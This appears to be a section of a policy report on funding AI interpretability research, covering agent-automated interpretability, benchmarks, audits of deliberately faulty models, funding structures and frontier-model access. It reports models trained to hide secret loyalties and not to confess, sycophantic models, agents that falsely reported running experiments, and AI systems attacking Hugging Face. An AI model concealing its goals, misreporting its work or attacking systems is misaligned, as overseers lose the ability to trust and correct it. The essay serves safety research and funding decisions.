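In *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP* (2021), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued against worrying about scale. He was responding to a call for interpretability research proposals from Open Philanthropy, a large American funder. Researchers almost never understood any part of a network well, he wrote, so it was too early to ask for methods that would work on all of it. Once they did understand small parts, he saw a very good chance that someone could automate the literal steps they had taken, efficiently enough for the largest models. He thought each good explanation would probably also teach them something about networks in general. He doubted that computing power would ever be the limit, because a field limited only by computing power would be one of the easiest parts of machine learning and would progress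 very fast.

Christiano judged an explanation by whether it could replace the thing it explained. Researchers had switched off a group of neurons that detect curves in an image network, which cut its accuracy by 3.3%. They then substituted a curve detector they had written by hand, which recovered half of the loss. Christiano thought this was the right approach but wanted the replacement to do at least as well as the original, since a crude approximation might also have recovered half. He said he would start to worry about scale if researchers explained many small circuits without the work getting easier or yielding any general lessons.

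The 2026 results on automation support him. Agents now carry out the steps of an ordinary investigation for a dollar or two. But these are the same steps people follow, and many of people's investigations end in a mediocre explanation, so running half a million of them would produce a great many mediocre explanations.

Having an agent do more work on each component doesn't clearly help either. Haklay and colleagues compared their agent with a simpler system, in which Claude saw a fixed set of experimental results and had to explain them in one attempt. On six circuits from earlier studies, the two did about equally well. But *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) reports that proposing and testing rival explanations of sparse autoencoder features worked better than a single attempt. The two studies used different components and scores, so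 it's hard to say which result is more typical.

Tigges and colleagues' 73% looks like progress on a weaker version of Christiano's test. They also replaced neurons with predictions made from an explanation, but the hand-written curve detector was an algorithm that its authors fully understood. In the newer work, a language model reads a description and guesses the activations, so some of the understanding is still inside the language model.

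In a talk called *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, the computer scientist Chenhao Tan said that by 2025 the difficulty had shifted from getting agents to run experiments to reviewing and trusting what they reported. Christiano's argument still mostly holds, since he was asking for a demanding test of explanations before anyone scaled them up. But he seems to have underestimated how soon labour would be easier to obtain than such a test.

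### What proof checkers did for mathematics

In autumn 2026, mathematicians saw what cheap AI labour can do in a field where people can check the results. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each (Zvi Mowshowitz, *New Math from OpenAI*, October 2026). The company posted solutions or progress on 372 of them, about 9%, and then withdrew three of the manuscripts over a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, October 2026). About 45% of the papers came with proofs that a computer can check (Xena Project, *...and the proof is checked in Lean*, November 2026).

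In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, which he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a small program checks that each step follows from the ones before. No one could reliably check a proof that long by reading it. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

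A checker like this makes it useful to fund many attempts, even if most of them fail. If a model fails on nine problems out of ten, the failures use up some computing time but damage nobody's reputation, because the checker rejects a bad proof at once. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intend, but it is only a few lines long and they only have to check it once.

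Interpretability researchers would like the same thing. A network is made of exact arithmetic, so they could in principle prove that a model never does a certain thing. But the proof would have to cover every possible input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, different texts of only 100 tokens, so a proof would need a way to cover vast numbers of them at once.

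Stating the claim may be harder still. Mathematicians have had a precise version of the Riemann hypothesis since 1859, and nobody has a precise version of "this model is deceiving the user". Also, an unreadable proof settles a theorem just as well as a readable one, but an explanation of 17 million lines would not help the person who had asked for it. (It might still be useful inside an automatic detector.)

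### Planted mechanisms and planted faults

Without proofs, researchers need another way to grade agents' work in bulk. One option, based on Jonas and Kording's work with a chip, is to test agents on networks whose workings people already know. AI can now write such networks. Takehi and colleagues had Astra design a way of playing Go on a small board, based on features such as how close each group of stones is to capture, and turn it into a network of 1.5 million weights. A funder could therefore commission thousands of these test networks.

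The closest result so far is encouraging. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) reviews Astra's eight experiments and separates the well-measured ones from the anecdotal ones. Astra looked for attention heads that copy earlier text in three small language models, and for each model its list exactly matched the one obtained by measurement.

A high score on these tests could still be weak evidence that an agent can do interpretability research. Astra found the copying heads with a method that human researchers had published, so it didn't have to discover one. Tests can also reveal the answer. In the game-playing networks, each input channel had a label for its role, and in one network the weights for the player lay along the bottom row, which strongly suggests a paddle and therefore Breakout. A network that someone has written as a program has tidy parts by design, so success there may not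 carry over to a trained one.

Audits of deliberately misaligned models avoid that problem because they use real language models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) released 56 such models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. The models don't disclose the behaviour when an auditor asks about it. An AI investigator tries to find it with different sets of tools, so researchers can compare the tools directly.

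The best tools on AuditBench used other AI models to write varied prompts for the model being audited. This is a sensible way to catch a faulty model, but it doesn't require looking inside one, so an agent could score highly without doing any interpretability. Scores also depended a lot on how the fault was trained into the model. Models that had learned the behaviour from invented documents were easier to audit than models that had learned it from examples of the behaviour, and further training not to confess made auditing harder. Nobody knows which of these cases an accidental fault would resemble.

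Low scores are still informative. Using only the weights, Astra failed in all four attempts to find a model trained to flatter its users. Once it could see attention patterns on texts of its choice, it picked the right model in all three pairs, but random guessing would do that one time in eight. The technology website Noqta reports that auditing agents found a hidden motive 12 to 15% of the time with natural language autoencoders (which turn activations into text) and less than 3% of the time with other tools. If that is right, the tool is a big improvement, but the auditor still fails at least 85% of the time.

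### Circuit benchmarks and predicted interventions

Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark for the more basic job of finding the right parts of a network. It covers four tasks and five models, and one half of it asks for the components that matter most for a task. The usual measure is faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that remains when researchers disable everything outside the proposed circuit:

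faithfulness = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(whole model) − *m*(nothing))

Here *m* is performance on the task. If the whole model scores 0.90, the model with everything disabled scores 0.50, and the circuit scores 0.86, faithfulness is 0.36 / 0.40 = 0.9. The benchmark measures faithfulness for circuits of different sizes, so a method does well if even its small circuits are faithful.

The other half concerns where a network stores a particular quantity. Researchers change the stored value and check whether the output changes as it should. The best method learned from training examples of the quantity, and sparse autoencoder features did no better than plain neurons.

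This benchmark is probably the closest thing the field has to a standard test, and it is good at exposing methods that don't work. But a faithful circuit is a list of parts, and an agent can produce the list without knowing what any of them does. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition on the benchmark in which entrants improved their circuits by combining several methods and dropping components with unstable effects. This is good engineering, but it isn't obvious that either technique adds any understanding. On the other half of the benchmark, more flexible methods of reading the activations brought large gains. However, a flexible enough method can do part of the computation itself, in which case some of the score reflects the method rather than the network.

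Haklay and colleagues also tried to grade the explanations by asking another AI to compare their agent's descriptions with those published by human researchers. Their agent looked competitive until they examined the cases more closely. Claude had apparently memorised the published answer for at least one task and could guess others from superficial clues. Some of the human answers were also doubtful. Earlier researchers had labelled one head as attending to the previous word, but on 150 ordinary texts the previous word got the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent would still have scored a point for reproducing that label.

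They suggest a check that needs no human answers. If two components do the same job, swapping them should make little difference to the model. This would catch a false claim that two heads do the same job, but not a false account of what that job is.

The best way to test an explanation of a network is to predict what will happen when a component is changed, then change it. Takehi and colleagues' best-known experiment worked roughly this way. Astra found that Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model, kept getting stuck repeating itself, traced the problem to what two of its layers were adding to the activations, and changed 0.016% of the weights to cancel it. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and the share of answers that hit the length limit fell from 93% to 33%. If looping was the obstacle, similar edits should barely help a model that rarely loops, and Gemma 3 270M,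 which rarely does, improved from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

That is good evidence about loops, but weaker evidence that Astra had found the particular weights responsible. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, got the same improvement by changing an eighth as many weights, using a standard optimisation method that runs in about a minute. Different edits can fix the same fault, so a successful fix doesn't show which explanation is correct.

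A behavioural test can also give the predicted result for the wrong reason. Shone and Dunlap studied models trained to forget dangerous cybersecurity knowledge. The models did worse on the relevant questions, as intended, but most of the training methods seemed to have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it.

Vague predictions are another problem, because "performance will fall" is true of almost any damage. A clever predictor can also make an explanation look better than it is. An AI that uses an explanation to predict a model's behaviour might be right 90% of the time, but the same AI might have been right 88% of the time without it, just from knowing how language models tend to behave. Only the two-point improvement should count as evidence for the explanation. Intervention with a control of this sort comes closest to what Lean does for mathematicians, though it covers only the inputs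 that somebody tried.

### Convincing explanations that are false

Agents write fluently even when they are wrong. Tan and colleagues found that their agents designed good experiments but often misread the measurements. Chenhao Tan describes a worse problem, in which some agents reported switching off components when their code showed they had not. His group is building a second agent to catch such errors by checking whether the first followed its plan, rerunning its experiments and testing its findings on new cases. Chenhao Tan believes that automation will not advance interpretability unless evaluation is partly automated too, but he concedes that there are no tools yet for evaluating the evaluator.

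An honest agent can also mislead itself by trying many explanations. Four or five rounds with three to five explanations in each come to about 18. If every one of them was false and each had a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, the chance that at least one would pass is

1 − 0.95¹⁸ ≈ 60%

The real figure should be lower, because many of the later explanations are revisions of earlier ones and the agent runs more than one test. But the agent reports only the final explanation, and a reader who doesn't know about the other 17 will find it more convincing than the evidence warrants. Testing it again on inputs the agent has never seen would remove most of this problem.

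Explanations that are true but incomplete are harder to catch. One neuron makes a model write "John", whether the name belongs to the password cracker or the Gospel author. It already had an automated description of the texts that activate it, but Shone and Dunlap point out that this description doesn't mention John. The description could have scored well on predicting when the neuron fires while omitting the only thing the neuron adds to the output.

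For now, people have to check at least a sample of the agents' descriptions, and their time costs far more than the agents'. Checking 1% of the descriptions of Llama's 458,752 neurons, at an hour each, would cost about $1.1 million at the illustrative salary and 2,000 working hours a year. That is more than it would cost to have agents write all the descriptions.

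## Central programmes, shared facilities and small groups

A funder must decide how to organise the work as well as how much to spend. The table compares the earlier programmes on six points and adds a hypothetical attempt to fully explain a leading language model.

| Programme | Defined endpoint | Measure of progress | Working method at the start | Divisible work | Falling unit cost | Control of funds |
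|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Genome Project | Yes | Bases sequenced | Yes | Yes | Yes | Several agencies, with peer review |
| Human Brain Project | No | None agreed | For a tiny piece of rat brain | Partly | Unclear | Three scientists, until 2015 |
| BRAIN Initiative | No | None overall | For some tools | Yes | For some tools | Agencies, through many grants |
| ITER | Yes | *Q* and triple product | In smaller machines | Yes, but the parts must fit | No | Seven members |
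| National Ignition Facility | Yes | *Q* | No | Hardly | No | One government |
| Sparse autoencoders | No | Reconstruction error | On a tiny model | Yes, by layer | Unclear | Each company |
| Full explanation of a leading model | Only in outline | A few strict tests | On small, specially trained models | Unknown | Perhaps, with AI agents | Nobody yet |

Only the genome project has a good answer in every column. NIF had an endpoint and a measure, so its researchers always knew how far they were from ignition, but they had no working method and needed ten extra years to find one. The sparse autoencoder teams had a method that worked on a tiny model, but nobody had shown that lowering the reconstruction error brought them closer to any of their goals.

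Neither of the brain programmes had an endpoint. The BRAIN Initiative has held together better than the other, probably because its many grants can succeed or fail independently. Six famous cases are too few for firm conclusions, and the programmes differed in many ways that the table leaves out. But they do suggest that a funder should look for a working method before paying for scale, and should check early that the measure of progress is related to the goal.

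How easily a funder can plan interpretability research depends on the aim. A funder who wants reliable detection can define an endpoint by listing the faults to detect and the acceptable error rates, and many groups can test detectors at the same time. Full explanation is harder to plan because nobody knows whether the work can be divided among groups. If every circuit in a model depends on hundreds of others, a thousand groups studying one circuit each may not produce an explanation of the whole model.

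### Small teams and new ideas

The best-known evidence on team size comes from Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*. They analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. For each one they asked whether later work cited it alone or together with the older work it had built on:

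*D* = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*)

Here *a* is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *b* is the number that cite both, and *c* is the number that cite only the references. If 60 later papers cite only the paper, 20 cite both and 20 cite only the references, *D* is 0.4. A high score means the paper replaced its predecessors as a starting point ("disruption"), while a negative score means it built on them.

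Two important physics papers show the difference. A 1987 paper that introduced a new model of how avalanches arise scored 0.86. A 1995 paper reporting a Bose-Einstein condensate, a state of matter that physicists had predicted 70 years earlier, scored −0.58, because people who cited it usually cited the earlier work too.

As teams grew from one person to 50, the average paper fell by about 70 percentiles in disruptiveness, the average software project by 50 and the average patent by 30. Most of the difference remained when Wu and colleagues compared the same people in teams of different sizes, so original people's preference for working alone can explain only part of it. They also found that large teams' work attracts attention quickly, while small teams' work succeeds later, if at all.

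However, the measure has serious problems. Most papers have a *D* close to zero, so a tiny change in the score can move a paper a long way up or down the ranking. A paper with a long list of references also tends to score lower, regardless of its content, because later papers are more likely to share at least one of those references. Alexander Petersen and colleagues reanalysed the relationship with this in mind and found that the effect of team size was remarkably small, and that it reversed for teams of eight or more.

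The number of authors on a paper is also a poor guide to how the research was organised, because a programme with a billion-dollar budget can publish most of its papers in groups of four. I therefore give this evidence less weight than the field's experience with sparse autoencoders. Large teams built the dictionaries, and a few people with simple probes showed what was wrong with them. This division of labour was useful, and both groups needed funding.

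### Central institutes and focused research organisations

A central institute would employ researchers directly, decide what they work on and own its machines. This suits tasks that require one trusted organisation to do the same thing for many years. The best example is keeping a secret collection of healthy and faulty models for testing detectors. If 50 universities each kept part of it, some of the answers would leak, and AI agents would learn them in training. Companies would also probably rather send sensitive material to one well-guarded building than to 50 campuses.

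An institute is less suited to choosing a method. There are only about 200 interpretability researchers in the world, so an institute that hired a thousand people would take most of the field and leave few outsiders able to say that it was wrong. Its researchers would also depend on its leaders for their next contract. A smaller institute that tests other people's tools and builds none of its own would avoid most of these problems.

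A focused research organisation is a temporary alternative. *Unblock research bottlenecks with non-profit start-ups* (Adam Marblestone and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a nonprofit with a full-time team, a single technical goal and fixed milestones. It typically costs $20 million to $100 million and runs for about five years. It is meant for projects that are too large for a university laboratory, produce few papers, and won't earn enough to attract investors.

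One of these organisations maintains Lean, a language that mathematicians use to check proofs. Thousands of people rely on Lean, but few academics could build a career on fixing its bugs. Interpretability has similar jobs. A team of 20 engineers working to milestones could build thousands of networks whose workings are known, or a system that reruns an AI agent's experiments to check whether it did what it reported.

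Focused research organisations would make much less sense for working out what a feature is, since nobody can promise to have a theory by the third year. The oldest are only about five years old, so there is little evidence yet on how often they succeed. Ten billion dollars would pay for 200 of them at $50 million each, but they would need about 4,000 staff, so ten organisations seems more realistic.

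### Experiments on shared models

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) lets researchers study large open models without running their own copies. A researcher writes code on a laptop to specify which activations to record or change. NDIF runs the code on a shared model and sends back the results. The National Science Foundation gave $9 million to launch NDIF, according to Northeastern University's *National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to advance the science of AI*.

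Small groups can save money by sharing chips. A model with 400 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a group needs at least ten of them just to hold the model, which would cost about $450,000 at the price in the illustrative budget. Fifty groups buying their own would spend about $22.5 million. Most of those chips would be idle most of the time, so a few shared copies of the model could probably serve all fifty groups.

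Spending on the shared facility is the easiest to justify, because its value doesn't depend on which method turns out to be right. Researchers can use the same facility to train a probe, describe neurons or show that somebody else's circuit is wrong. It also makes results easier to check, because a critic can rerun the experiment on exactly the same model. But the facility can't supply ideas or people, and it would be hard to spend a billion dollars on it. Even at 50 times its original grant, it would cost $450 million.

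Some questions also require more than a model's weights. To find out why a model behaves in an unwanted way, researchers may need its training data, which most developers of open models do not release. Ai2, a nonprofit institute in Seattle, publishes the data and code along with the weights. In September 2026 Ai2 described how Goodfire had used them to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples, and to test fixes that kept the general benefits of the training. A large programme could pay for more models released this way, which commercial developers have little reason to provide.

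### DARPA's five challenges

With challenge-led grants, an agency publishes a list of problems and invites researchers to propose solutions. *AI Forge* is the guide to one such programme, which DARPA runs with the National Science Foundation and a federal centre for AI standards. Eight leading AI companies and officials from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies agreed on the problems at a workshop in January 2026. University teams compete for short projects and get access to computing and models on the scale the companies use.

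The interpretability part has five challenges:

1. Find which internal mechanisms cause a decision, and predict how they will behave under stress.
2. Explain failures that develop over many steps, without looking inside the model.
3. Produce explanations automatically, for different kinds of user, and keep checking that they are true.
4. Trace why an AI agent took a particular sequence of actions.
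5. Evaluate AI systems that do scientific research, even when they know more than the experts.

Only the first is clearly mechanistic interpretability. The second excludes it, and the fifth is mainly about judging results. A government could therefore spend a large "interpretability" budget but fund rather little research on what happens inside networks.

The third challenge is well chosen. DARPA warns that automatic explanations may be "fluent but unfaithful", a problem researchers met when they tried to use AI agents, and it requires continuous verification along with the automation.

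All five challenges are questions, though, and none has a score that would count as an answer. DARPA plans to revise the list every six months, which is sensible in a field that moves this fast, but a team that has made no progress on one version of a challenge could apply under the next. A funder could reduce this risk by attaching a test to each challenge and keeping the old tests when the wording changes.

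### What would a billion-dollar prize ask for?

A prize lets a funder pay for a result without choosing a method, which should be appealing in a field where researchers have changed their minds about methods. Martian, an interpretability company, is offering $1 million for work on four weaknesses: explanations often fail outside the examples that produced them, engineers rarely use the tools, findings cover only narrow tasks, and the methods don't scale to leading models. It is particularly interested in models that write code, because tests give a clear pass or fail result for each program.

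Martian wants benchmarks that compare each method with simple alternatives such as probes and clever prompts. It also wants tests of whether a repair breaks something that used to work, which few interpretability papers check. Judges will decide how much progress each paper could make on the four problems, with no set result that would count as solving them. That is reasonable for $1 million. For $1 billion, the losers would certainly dispute the judges' opinion, so the funder would need a question with a clear answer.

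Suppose that the question is about reliable detection. The winner has to find the hidden fault in 95% of faulty models and raise a false alarm on fewer than 1 in 1,000 healthy ones. To show that a false alarm rate is below *p* with 95% confidence, the organisers need *n* healthy models on which the tool raises no alarm at all, where

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ≈ 3/*p*

For *p* = 1/1,000, the organisers need about 3,000 healthy models. AuditBench, the largest comparable collection described so far, has 56 models, all of them faulty. The organisers could make slightly different versions of a few open models, but 3,000 closely related models would not provide 3,000 separate tests of a tool.

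An entrant might also win without doing any interpretability, since the best tools on AuditBench worked by writing varied prompts. That should satisfy a funder who only wants to find faults, but one who wants to understand neural networks would have spent a billion dollars on work that doesn't explain them.

Even a precise target can be the wrong one. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could improve its predictions of film ratings by 10%. A team won in 2009, but Netflix never used the full winning system because the last gains in accuracy did not seem worth the engineering effort. A target for interpretability could go out of date even sooner. Martian points out that most methods examine a single pass through the network, but newer models reason over many steps and use outside tools. A question written in 2023 for a billion-dollar programme would probably have been about single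 passes.

Prizes also pay too late for a university group that needs salaries now, so they would mostly attract companies that can afford to lose. I think a series of prizes of $1 million to $10 million is much more promising. Each would be for recovering the workings of a network that the organisers built. The organisers would already know the answer, so judging would cost little, and a badly written question would waste little money.

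### Access to leading models

None of these arrangements gives outsiders access to the most capable commercial models, and OpenAI's recent agreements show how hard that access is to get. In September 2026, after OpenAI's AI systems had attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. On 16 November OpenAI named its first four assessors.

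| Assessor | What it studies | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
| Goodfire | Model internals, mainly to monitor and debug training | Reports chiefly to OpenAI's own researchers, and publishes some findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples saved versions of the model and reads training and monitoring records |
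| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests catch deception and similar faults | Six weeks, with a handful of models |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in the most detail. Transluce's staff work in OpenAI's offices on OpenAI's devices. They can read the models' raw chains of thought, selected internal tests and many records of earlier runs. OpenAI approves the staff in advance and decides on any request for more access. It can ask Transluce to remove confidential information from the report, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI hasn't released.

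In return, Transluce can tell the public what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full report. Transluce says its access is not "employee-level", and its list of terms doesn't mention weights or activations. Goodfire is the only one of the four assessors whose assignment is mainly about a model's internals. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. He is glad OpenAI is getting the help, but such help is different from independent research.

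The rules on talking to staff are also strict. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain its limits publicly as essential to the deal. However, Mowshowitz quotes Apollo as saying that it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

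A dispute followed within three weeks. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI was treating the assignment as "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation.

More money would not have changed much here. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, and OpenAI pays for the computing. OpenAI is protecting its trade secrets and the security of its models, and it presumably doesn't want to lose control over bad news. A company that considered paying more than $5 billion for Goodfire is unlikely to give these up for a research grant. Governments can be more persuasive, because they can pass laws or make access a condition of buying a company's products.

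This limits a programme less if findings from open models carry over to the companies' models, because researchers can then develop tools in public and need the companies only for a final check. But Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company is still training a model or using it internally. Outsiders who test a model only after its release would miss those risks.

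NDIF's design suggests a partial solution, in which a company keeps its weights on its own machines, runs experiments for approved researchers and sends back only the results. The company would have to limit how much data each experiment returned, since enough activations could reveal a good deal about the model. It would still have to agree to the arrangement, but it would need to trust researchers much less than if it gave them a copy of the weights.

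### Could interpretability make AI more capable?

Some people who worry about AI oppose a large programme because knowledge of how neural networks work could also help companies build more powerful systems. Nate Soares, whose book recommends a billion dollars for interpretability, shares part of this concern. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), he supports the research but urges people to keep private any results that could significantly advance the most capable AI.

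In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Dan Fu and colleagues investigated why a faster alternative to attention was worse at language. They tested it on two small recall tasks, one from interpretability research on attention heads. It did badly on both, so they designed a new layer to fix the problem. Several open models now use later relatives of that layer alongside attention. GPT-6 Astra's repair of a looping Qwen model also raised that model's mathematics score.

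The usual reply is that companies already employ far more people to make models more capable, and these people rarely need to know how a network works. The Qwen example partly supports this, because Barry got the same improvement with a standard optimisation method and no explanation of the network. If interpretability sped up AI progress by 1%, a development that would have taken five years would arrive about 18 days sooner, and a reliable detector of deception would be worth much more than that lost time.

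The reply works for today's results, but it gets weaker as the programme succeeds. With a full explanation of how a model reasons, engineers would know what to improve, so nobody can be confident that the effect would stay near 1%. Detectors carry less of this risk, because knowing that a model is lying doesn't help engineers make it better at a subject such as physics.

A funder could ask a few outsiders to review findings about training methods before publication and release most other work immediately. The review would conflict with a daily-release rule like the genome project's and would slow down critics as well as engineers. I would accept that delay only for results that clearly point to a more capable model.

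### Paying in stages

A staged programme would commit a small part of the ten billion dollars now and the rest only if stated results arrive. NIH did this with its 1996 sequencing pilot, which it would expand only if it succeeded. For interpretability the stages might look like this:

| Stage | Length | Cost | What it pays for | Result needed to continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | $400 million | Test models, shared access, training, and small groups with competing methods | Auditors who look inside models find at least twice as many hidden faults as equally funded auditors who don't |
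| 2 | 2 years | $1.6 billion | Focused research organisations for the methods that passed | The tools keep their stated error rates on new models, including at least two commercial ones |
| 3 | 5 years | $8 billion | Large-scale use, and a central institute for testing | Yearly tests on models that nobody has examined before |

The $400 million could include $200 million for 500 trainees, $100 million for test models and shared access, $80 million for 20 groups of three researchers, and $20 million for four teams whose only job is to beat those groups' results using simpler methods. This plan would employ about 80 experienced researchers, so most of the field would remain independent.

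The tests in the last column concern detection. A funder who wants full explanation would need different tests, such as whether researchers can correctly predict failures that outsiders have chosen. In either case, people outside the programme should write the tests before funding starts, as the National Research Council did for NIF. The tests should not be based on how much of a network researchers have described. By that kind of measure, the genome project looked like a failure in early 1999, and sparse autoencoders would have passed easily.

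If funding comes in stages, good people may not leave a permanent job for a programme that could end in two years, so the funder should guarantee another year's pay if it does. A small group may also need more than two years to show that a promising idea works, so the funder could keep supporting a few such groups whatever the results of the first stage.

The strongest case against staging is that there may be no time for it. The plan above takes nine years, and Amodei thought in 2025 that extremely capable AI could arrive within two. Suppose that a careful start gives the programme a 20% chance of success and a rushed one 15%, because a rushed programme is more likely to back the wrong method. Suppose too that staging delays the result by two years, and that each year there is a chance *h* that success will come too late to matter. Staging is the better choice if

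0.20 × (1 − *h*)² > 0.15

which is true when *h* is below about 13%. Someone who expects very powerful AI within a few years would put *h* well above that, and should prefer to start everything at once. For such a person the wasted money is a minor concern.

But staging would probably delay the work by much less than two years. A programme that had all ten billion dollars on the first day would still have to train researchers and build test models before it could use most of the money. A staged programme could also plan the second stage, and recruit for it, while the first was running. If staging delayed the work by only six months, it would be the better choice for any *h* below about 44%.
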